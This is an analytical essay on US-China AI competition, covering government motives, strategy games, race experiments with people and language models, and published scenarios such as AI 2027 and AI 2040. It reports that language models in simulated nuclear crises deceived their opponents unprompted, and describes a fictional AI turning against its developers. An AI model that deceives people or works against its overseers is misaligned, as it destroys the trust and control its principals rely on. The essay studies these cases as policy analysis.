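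Official plans provide some evidence of a race. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party officials, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. But the term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots, and the Politburo called for attention to the risks as well.

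Chinese companies have stated their aims more plainly. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that its goal was AGI and that it was short of advanced chips, not money. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, called AGI its main objective. That month Alibaba said it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing over three years. American chip controls have not stopped this work. Wu says that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. The companies' continued work is weaker evidence of their aims than their statements are, since a company that sells chatbots needs good models whether or not it believes in AGI.

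The best evidence that China puts adoption first comes from the central government's more recent instructions. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI development should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications. That August the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 but sets no target for reaching AGI.

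Spending suggests the same conclusion. Alibaba's three-year figure was about half of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2025. The Chinese state also spreads its money across several technologies. A fund announced in March 2025, which officials expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, covers quantum technology and hydrogen as well as AI. But low spending on computing may reflect how few advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so it is better evidence of capability than of motive.

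China's safety rules fit either view. Companies must register most chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. A government in an all-out race might drop such checks. But the assessments deal largely with political content, and they do not prevent a company from training a more powerful model and using it internally. National guidance published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is not binding.

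China's international proposals don't settle its motives either. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported. A government that feared accidents would want international rules, but so would one that was behind and hoped to slow the leader. Under the costly-signal test, proposals that China can make without giving anything up reveal little about which it is.

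Overall, the evidence suggests that the central government is putting adoption first, while some leading companies are pursuing AGI. The government's policy may be conditional. The "eight worlds" essay argues that China's choice depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be, and that it would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States achieved superintelligence. The leadership's allocation of scarce chips would be a good test. If it took chips from companies that serve millions of users and gave them to one laboratory for a giant training run, the adoption-first view would be hard to defend.

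### Who decides in China?

Modelling Beijing and the companies as separate actors makes it easier to understand why Beijing's plans differ from what the companies say. The party leadership sets priorities and can stop almost any company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. If the leadership decided to join a pause, companies that wanted to continue would probably have to obey. As long as it has not made that decision, the companies' ambitions matter more.

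Ministries have narrower concerns. The commerce ministry deals with trade, the foreign ministry promotes China's proposals abroad, and the internet regulator approves chatbots. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the regulator had told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Yet Chinese companies were renting high-end American chips in other countries' data centres, a practice that the United States moved to block that month.

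China seems inconsistent when it turns down American chips at home but rents them abroad. Its companies may want the best chips they can get, while its officials want to keep the home market for Chinese manufacturers. A single planner might also do both, renting foreign chips until Chinese ones were good enough. To decide between these explanations, an analyst would need to know whether the government encouraged the rentals or opposed them.

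Local officials also have their own reasons to build data centres, such as promotion and economic growth. In July 2025 Xi complained that officials proposing new projects always named AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and he asked whether every province had to develop them. An observer who counted every new data centre as part of a national race for AGI would include projects that Xi had publicly questioned.

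### How the United States may look from Beijing

Analysts in Beijing have just as much trouble interpreting the United States. At one press conference in November, President Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and also said "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Seven weeks later, according to Bessent, Trump agreed with Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI.

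Observers can also interpret the relationship between the American government and its AI companies differently. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as an agreement to "self-police". An American critic may see a government that will not regulate its companies, while a Chinese official may see six companies publicly backing their president.

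According to research by Xiao (2025) that Patell and Guest cite, the Chinese military researchers mentioned earlier linked DeepMind with American power in reaction to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. DeepMind was a private company based in London, so the researchers may have exaggerated the link, but Patell and Guest point out that the American military has since signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Späth reports that in February 2026 a Pentagon system using Anthropic's Claude helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. A Chinese general therefore has some reason to see improvements in Anthropic's models as a gain for the American military, whatever the company's motives.

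Yet the same American government spent months arguing over whether to restrict Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore. The company bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on an export-control list for months, but that the Commerce Department "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Sources told Caputo and Curi (*Scoop*, Axios, 2026) that Trump had approved action on chip sales three times while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, stalled.

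All three of Allison's explanations fit. The bargaining explanation is that Lutnick resisted and had the authority to delay. The organisational one is that his department worked badly. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quotes former officials describing "chaos" and "micromanaging" there. Trump offered something close to the rational-actor explanation. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports him saying that Lutnick might have delayed because acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". If Trump was content to wait, the delay was American policy.

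The policy changed abruptly in November. On the 16th the Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The scandal over Huang, which made the Commerce Department's delay harder to defend, seems to explain the timing of the announcement better than a plan by Trump to put pressure on Xi before their meeting. Anyone who treated the United States as a single actor might have inferred such a plan, but on the day of the announcement Trump told reporters that he did not think it wise to insult China just before arriving.

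Officials in Beijing apparently reached a similar conclusion. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they attributed the new restrictions to divisions in the administration, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said in the same report that the summit would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China. The two views are compatible because American officials can agree on competing with China while disagreeing about how and when to do it.

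Labels such as "hawk" and "dove" would have misled an analyst here. Trump said one of the two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a blow-up. In the chip dispute over Megaspeed, Bessent was the one pressing for tougher action. But he also leads the American side of the talks with China on AI risks. An analyst who had classed him as a hawk because of the dispute might have expected him to oppose those talks.

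### The US-China dialogue on AI

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start the talks. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first session had taken place as part of wider trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

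After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government published an account of what they had agreed. In both accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American account refers to the technology as SI, while the Chinese one uses AI. Trump said Xi seemed to like his name for it, but according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

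On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The two sides reached their understanding about human control of military AI at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. It did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but it is unconfirmed whether it went ahead. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman again criticised American export controls and warned of a "technological iron curtain".

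Game theory would predict the dialogue, since the two rivals are in a mixed-motive game. Each wants to be ahead, and neither wants an AI agent to shut down its hospitals by accident. An analyst can explain why they are talking without examining the internal workings of either government.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the incident channel to work, both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff. Without the reporting rules, a government might fail to send a warning because it did not know about the incident, and the other side could easily mistake this for concealment.

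Bessent, who runs the Treasury, described the military understanding in a television interview, but the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would have to follow it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. If either military builds its procedures around speed, officers may approve whatever the AI recommends, even though both presidents meant what they said.

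Domestic politics limits the dialogue too. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the Democrats to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. In Putnam's terms, this would shrink Trump's win-set on chips but might leave room for an agreement about accidents. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests discussing chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, but neither side could then offer concessions on chips in return for safety measures.

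### When one actor is enough

The simplest argument for treating a government as one actor is that its divisions may not affect the question at issue. The "eight worlds" essay accepts that Chinese institutions may act differently, but argues that China as a whole will come close to either racing or not racing. Similarly, in the United States, Bessent and Lutnick disagreed about Megaspeed, but nothing suggests that either would let China take the lead in AI. An analyst asking whether the American government would accept a one-sided pause can ignore their dispute.

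Leaders can also overrule their officials. The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued against Allison in 1972 that American presidents choose their senior officials and usually get their way on matters they care about. By this reasoning, an official who defies the president for months is probably working on something the president considers minor, or doing what the president privately prefers. A leader would give far more attention to a decision to join or leave an AI race than to a Singaporean data-centre company, so officials' resistance to that decision should matter less.

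Every added faction also gives the analyst more to guess. A model of China as one actor that may be any of three types needs two probabilities, since the third follows from them. A model with four such actors (the party leadership, the ministries, the local governments and the companies) needs eight, plus three numbers for how often each actor prevails, making eleven in all. An analyst with a dozen observed decisions could choose these numbers to fit almost any history. In 1992, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond made the related complaint that Allison's bargaining model contains so many variables that it leaves almost nothing out.

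Modelling a government as several actors is most useful when the analyst knows who controls the decision and has evidence of what that person or organisation wants, independent of the conduct being explained. In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department controlled the list. Someone who also knew in the spring that Lutnick opposed tighter limits could have predicted the delay, even though four other agencies wanted action and the president had reportedly approved it. An analyst who inferred Lutnick's opposition only from the delay could not then use it to explain the delay.

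The new Congress offers a chance to test whether the United States is better modelled as one actor or two. If Trump in effect decides US policy alone, chip controls should stay much as they are while he and Xi get along. If Congress is a separate actor with its own aims, the controls may tighten even while the two presidents remain on good terms. An analyst can write down both forecasts before January and later check whether including Congress improved the prediction.

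## What happens when people or language models play the rivals?

A mathematical model shows what an actor with certain motives would do if it reasoned perfectly. In a strategy exercise, people play the actors and make the decisions, usually under time pressure and often while someone on another team is deceiving them. Unlike the players in the models above, they can misunderstand each other or change their minds. But the organisers still have to decide what each actor wants, and they do so partly through choices that seem logistical.

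### How an exercise fixes motives

Game designers most obviously shape players' motives through the role brief, a short description of the person or organisation a player represents. A player whose brief says that investors expect the company to be first is already inclined to play as a dominance seeker. Victory conditions probably matter as much, because players like to win. If a team can win only by building the most powerful AI, a player who would personally prefer to hold has little reason to do so. A rule that every team loses if an AI escapes control gives that player a reason to hold.

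Organisers also determine motives by choosing who plays. A retired general and a safety researcher given the same brief may lead the same country very differently. If nobody plays an actor, it has whatever motives the organisers write into the script.

The facilitator runs the game and rules on whether each action succeeds. If the facilitator lets every secret project go undetected, players will notice within a turn or two that cheating gives them an advantage.

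### Intelligence Rising

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about a race to advanced AI, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In each turn, every team picks two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects, without knowing the others' choices. It may keep either decision secret. The facilitator then works out the results, partly by rolling dice, and keeps a score of each team's budget and its military, cyber and "soft" power.

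Each team has its own victory conditions, but under some conditions everybody loses. A team that reaches the most advanced AI has to roll for safety, and the story ends badly if any team's AI is unsafe. If two teams each have an 80% chance of a safe AI, both AIs are safe only 64% of the time. This makes it a mixed-motive game, although the facilitators describe it as "implicitly zero sum", and many players seem to have treated it that way.

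Most games had 8 to 12 players, who came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, among other places. At least 39 games included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Five larger games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Of the games played in person, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China.

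The facilitators saw a great deal of racing, and the companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. The companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then neglected it as the most advanced AI came within reach. In most games, teams secretly did things they publicly condemned. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

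Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party secretly broke it. Teams sometimes paused before reaching the most advanced AI, often with good results, and almost every game had at least one team that championed safety. But no team that had the most advanced AI delayed deploying it over safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

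### Does this support the adversarial assumption?

The short timetable may partly explain the missing delays, which otherwise look like strong evidence that rivals will race whatever they say, especially as many of the players cared about AI safety in their own lives. The 43 games took almost 200 hours, so a typical session lasted an afternoon. If a team holds back in the last turn, the others have no later turn in which to return the favour, so the team is in the one-shot version of the RAND game described earlier instead of the repeated one. A player who would hold back in a race with years to run may well deploy near the end of a session.

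The broken agreements are also weaker evidence of bad faith than they seem. The facilitator asks each party privately whether it will comply or cheat. If an agreement has four parties that decide independently, and each has less than an 84% chance of complying, at least one will cheat more than half the time. So the facilitators' observation is compatible with parties that each comply four times out of five. A treaty that collapses as soon as anyone cheats would still fail more often than not, but an adviser deciding whether to trust one particular rival needs the figure for a single party. The private question may also suggest cheating to players who had not considered it.

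Corporate and national interests clashed mostly on the American side. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often sat together and planned their turns jointly, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American companies typically sided with their government too, but they wanted something in return, such as light regulation, and they acted without its knowledge far more often than Chinese companies did. When an American company and the government formed a partnership, the company often kept the final say over deployment.

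Some of this came from the facilitators' rulings. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, it had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think these obstacles are realistic, and they may be right, but a game with this rule cannot provide evidence that nationalisation is harder in the United States. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless the governments acted early, and in most games companies did outpace them. The players themselves created the close bond between Beijing and its companies. That bond fits poorly with the real companies that rented American chips abroad while officials discouraged using those chips at home.

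Most of the evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators. They helped design the game, wrote the paper with a colleague, and regularly compared notes over the years, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The colleague, who had not run any games, asked them to list their answers separately before discussing them, which should have helped a little. But they mostly report their findings in phrases such as "in most games", and they would remember a betrayal in the last ten minutes more easily than a treaty that everyone kept.

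Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They add that players, most of them from Europe and the United States, were more comfortable playing Western actors, and that even American citizens found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This shows how educated Westerners interested in AI imagine Beijing, but is very weak evidence of Beijing's actual approach.

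### Two Moonshots

In another series of exercises, run by RAND, everyone plays the same side. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who recommend a course of action to the American president. Writing for RAND, Rich Girven says that his team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios, and that the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

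Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on six runs of the scenario called Two Moonshots. The officials first learn from their intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support. Nobody plays China. The first intelligence report establishes that China is racing, a question the real evidence leaves open.

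The participants all faced the same rival and served the same country, but they gave different advice. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over the other recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who stressed the risks to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

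Beliefs about the technology explain much of the difference between the two groups' recommendations, though someone who read only the recommendations might have called one group hawks and the other doves. In Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the loser's payoff was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. So two advisers who both care only about the United States can disagree about restraint because one thinks a lead in AGI would last and the other thinks the loser would soon catch up.

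The influence could also run the other way. Someone who already wanted to confront China might find the idea of a lasting lead attractive because it justifies confrontation. Predd and colleagues observed participants' beliefs rather than assigning them, so the exercise cannot separate these explanations. A later series could do so by giving half the groups an intelligence estimate that any lead would last ten years, and the other half one that it would last six months. With enough groups, a difference in their advice would have to come from the estimate, but six runs would be too few.

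### People in a simplified race

To test one influence at a time, researchers need a simpler game that many people can play. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as competing companies. Each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more money each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds.

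The company that had gone furthest won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. Only a winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was a maximum set by the researchers (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race in which each side made the same choice every time.

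| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10%, racing is better whatever the other side does, and two racers do slightly better than two careful players. The other rows are stag hunts. At 60%, a player should hold only if the other is at least 68% likely to hold, but at 90%, a 3% likelihood is enough.

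However, players could change course during the race, so playing safe no matter what the opponent did was a poor strategy. A single unsafe move would win the whole prize against an opponent who never reacted, at a risk of only 10% even in the bottom row. Careful players could protect themselves only by being ready to respond to one.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, and a separate test of each participant's appetite for risk didn't predict how they would play. They then looked for other patterns and found that people responded to their opponents. When the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would next choose unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. For someone who would otherwise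 choose it half the time, this means choosing it about 65% of the time.

Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the paper's title suggests, but the evidence for this is weaker. After both players had chosen safely, the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers found both patterns after their main predictions had failed, so both need testing with new participants.

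Many of these people behaved like conditional cooperators, or at least like players who match what they see. But a setback in this game hurts only the company that suffers it, so participants who played safe were protecting their own winnings. The experiment therefore cannot show how people behave when their recklessness endangers everyone, as it does in most of the models discussed earlier.

### Language models in the same race

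Language models can play thousands of such games at little cost, which makes them an appealing substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same two-player race, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 players' races per model with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
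|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Most of the models played more uniformly than their averages suggest. Pham and colleagues ran a clustering program on all the races, and it found eleven groups of races with similar sequences of moves. People's races appeared in all eleven. Three cautious groups covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two groups, in which both sides started with a safe move, covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half its races fitted none of the groups. Its average was almost the same as the human one, but its choices depended little on its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices.

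Claude Opus 5's 33% comes from an all-or-nothing rule. It chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Two players who each knew that the other would reason the same way would also do this, because in the payoff table above they do best if both race in the top row and both hold in the bottom row. A model playing against its own copy may be close to that position, but two companies with different aims are not. The model's safe play at high risk is therefore poor evidence that such companies could trust each other.

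An analyst who used a Gemini model to represent a rival would conclude that the rival nearly always races, and one who used GPT-5-nano would conclude the opposite. Running the game a hundred times with the same model would not help, because the results would mostly reflect that model's tendencies rather than the variety found among a hundred people.

The role description given to a model can change its play even more than the choice of model does. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive in six ways, from very cautious to very bold. In the models they tested across the whole scale, moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because models follow the description so closely, they are useful for exploring what a given motive implies. But an analyst who describes a rival as ruthless and then sees the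 model race has learned nothing about the actual rival.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not in the main comparison. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. When the words "safe" and "unsafe" were replaced with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's play if P meant safe but not if Q did. The seven models in the main comparison may well do better, but until someone tests them, an analyst should not treat their moves as considered strategy.

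### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Rivals in a simple race cannot make threats or promises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, into simulated nuclear crises where they could signal one intention and act on another. The models predicted their opponents' moves, reasoned about credibility and reputation, and changed their strategies with experience. They also deceived their opponents, without being instructed to, by signalling intentions they did not mean to follow.

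The models differed a good deal in how they escalated. Gemini 3 Flash was aggressive and willing to deceive throughout. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its targets even as it escalated to strategic nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 was patient and skilful when a crisis had no fixed end, but was vulnerable to nuclear gambles driven by deadlines.

The last result matters most for modelling rivals. An analyst who watched only the open-ended crises would have missed this weakness. The worst risks in Intelligence Rising also came near the end. The similarity may be a coincidence, but designers of AI exercises should expect the length of an exercise to influence how hostile the rivals appear.

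*AI Arms and Influence* attributes the models' deception to their training on human language, including books on strategy. If that is right, their play may reflect what people have written about nuclear crises more than how leaders behave in them. Writers on strategy have written far more about threats and bluffs than about crises that officials settled quietly.

### Using an exercise as evidence

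Exercises are good at revealing options that an analyst has left out. After years of watching states in the game attack because they feared what a victorious rival would do to them, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think that a good outcome often depends on an agreement to let both democratic and non-democratic governments survive, whoever wins. A table whose only choices are race and hold would omit this option. The agreement would not restrict the race, but it would make losing less terrible, which would lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A single game is enough to discover such an idea, which an analyst can then examine by other means. *AI 2027* and other written scenarios have drawn on exercises for similar reasons.

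Hidden assumptions also come to light, because players have to act on them. For example, a plan that begins "once a rival reaches AGI" assumes that the government can quickly assess whether one has. Participants in Two Moonshots found that their advice depended on whether the American company really had AGI and whether the Chinese timetable was possible, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

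An exercise could show how often real rivals would cooperate only if its players wanted what real leaders want and had as much to lose, and if the facilitator's rulings matched what would happen in the world. Otherwise, the share of games that end in agreement reflects the briefs, the players and the rules. Running more games would measure that share more precisely, but it wouldn't make it a better guide to how real rivals would behave. This is the main danger of using language models, because they can play enough games overnight to produce an impressively exact percentage.

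Comparisons within an exercise are more trustworthy, provided the organisers change one thing and keep everything else the same. The players of Intelligence Rising may have refused to delay deployment because they wanted to win whatever the consequences, or because the session was about to end. A facilitator could find out by rolling a die after each turn to determine whether the game ends, much as Fernández Domingos and Han did, and seeing whether any team then delays deployment.

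## How do published AI scenarios portray rivals, and how realistic are the results?

A scenario's authors decide what every side does, so a rival can upset a plan only if the authors let it. Readers can learn a lot about a scenario by asking what its authors think each rival wants, whether events can change that, and whether one side is wiser than real governments and companies tend to be. Four published works differ on these questions, and an important turn in each depends on the answer.

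### Rivals that change and rivals that don't

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast of a race to superintelligence, written as a story. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, wants to beat both China and its American competitors, so it concentrates on AIs that can speed up AI research. China's leader at first prefers to invest in manufacturing. By mid-2026 he fears falling too far behind, so he pools the country's AI research under DeepCent, also fictional, and his spies prepare to steal OpenBrain's models. They steal one in early 2027. That September, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is working against them. In October a memo about the problem leaks, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using the AI, knowing that DeepCent is about two months behind.

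The story has two endings. If the committee carries on, AI exterminates humanity. If it pauses, people keep control of AI, but a very small group ends up with most of the power. Nobody in the story is especially wise or wicked. The Chinese leader starts to race because America is racing, much as a conditional cooperator would, and the committee's dilemma depends on his change of mind. If he had stuck to manufacturing, DeepCent would probably have been further behind and a pause would have looked less risky, although OpenBrain would still have had a reason to hurry because of its American competitors.

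Rivals never change their minds in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that governments fail to create any international arrangement able to stop dangerous AI development. If AI can give its owner an overwhelming advantage, the superpowers race for it, because each would otherwise be at the winner's mercy. The race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is about to lose attacks first, or people lose control of the AI. Under these assumptions, a state that only wants to survive has as much reason to race as one that wants to rule. But ruling out a treaty does not rule out restraint, because selfish rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back without one if the danger is high enough.

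In their "eight worlds" essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman leave the rival's motive open. China races in four of the eight worlds. But whether it races depends partly on the answers to the essay's other questions. If China would start racing "overnight" once the United States achieved superintelligence, as the essay suggests, then a world with American superintelligence and a China that stays out of the race would not last long.

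### A wise America and an ordinary China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation rather than a prediction. It begins much like the earlier story, but the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Until the mid-2030s, companies keep developing AI under a limit that both countries raise together. They then stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

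In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, explains that America is written to make only good choices. Everyone else has to behave believably, which includes "trying to thwart America when incentivized to do so". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

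The table compares the four works.

| Work | What the rival wants | Can this change? | Who is unusually wise? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | To avoid being left behind | Yes, China decides to race in 2026 | Nobody | Whether OpenBrain can afford to pause |
| Amadori and colleagues | To survive, and to dominate if it can | No | Nobody | Whether a losing superpower attacks |
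| Eight worlds | Either to race or to use existing AI | Yes, as AI advances | Nobody | Which world America should prepare for |
| Plan A | Security, and an advantage if it can get one | Its beliefs change more than its aims | America | Whether the two countries reach a deal |

### Counting the chips

Plan A assumes that China signs the deal because it has mixed motives, but designs the deal for an adversary that will cheat as much as it can. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gives a good reason for this caution. Even a government that thinks AI is very dangerous would gain power by having an AI slightly better than the agreed limit. Fear may therefore persuade both governments to set a lower limit without removing the temptation to exceed it.

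The two governments first take joint control of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is the easy part because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The governments then look for existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. Sales records lead inspectors to many of the others. The governments move all these chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.

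The paper estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The paper calculates that this secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the deal is safe for about that long. The deal becomes less safe as chips and algorithms improve. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can no longer hope to find every project.

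The hidden chips matter so little at first because there are so few of them, as an author's reply under the announcement shows. At the start of 2029 in the scenario, the world has computing power equal to about 200 million Nvidia H100 chips, and about half of it goes to AI research and development. The secret Chinese project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, or 1.5% of China's chips if China owns about a sixth of the world's total. The project therefore has about a 200th of the computing power that everyone else was using for research. A reader calculated that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, taking more than ten years to do work that an open race would have finished in about one.

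The secret project can also read everyone else's research, because the deal requires companies to publish it. The authors try to limit this benefit by having public progress come mainly from more computing power, which a hidden project cannot copy. If someone found a much more efficient way to train AI, the 1.5% would be worth far more than they assume.

They put the chance that a secret project would stay hidden and advance fast enough at less than 10%, and conclude that China would not find it worth trying. The probability alone doesn't support that conclusion, because at 10% the project is worthwhile if failure would harm China less than a ninth as much as success would benefit it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog adds that China benefits from the deal even if its secret project fails, because the deal slows America down. Discovery would deter China only if it did China serious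 harm, for example by putting it back in a race it was losing.

The verification technology is another weak point. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, put the initial cost of the equipment at a few billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre. But much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring has not started or is not on track. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to near-complete coverage in about three years.

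### Why China might sign

The authors give two main reasons why China would agree to a deal. Chinese leaders share some of American leaders' worries, such as rapid social disruption and the possibility that AI will destroy everyone. They are also behind, so a deal that guarantees a tie is better for them than the race. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated their war effort while Soviet spies stole atomic bomb secrets. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, with no more trust than there was then.

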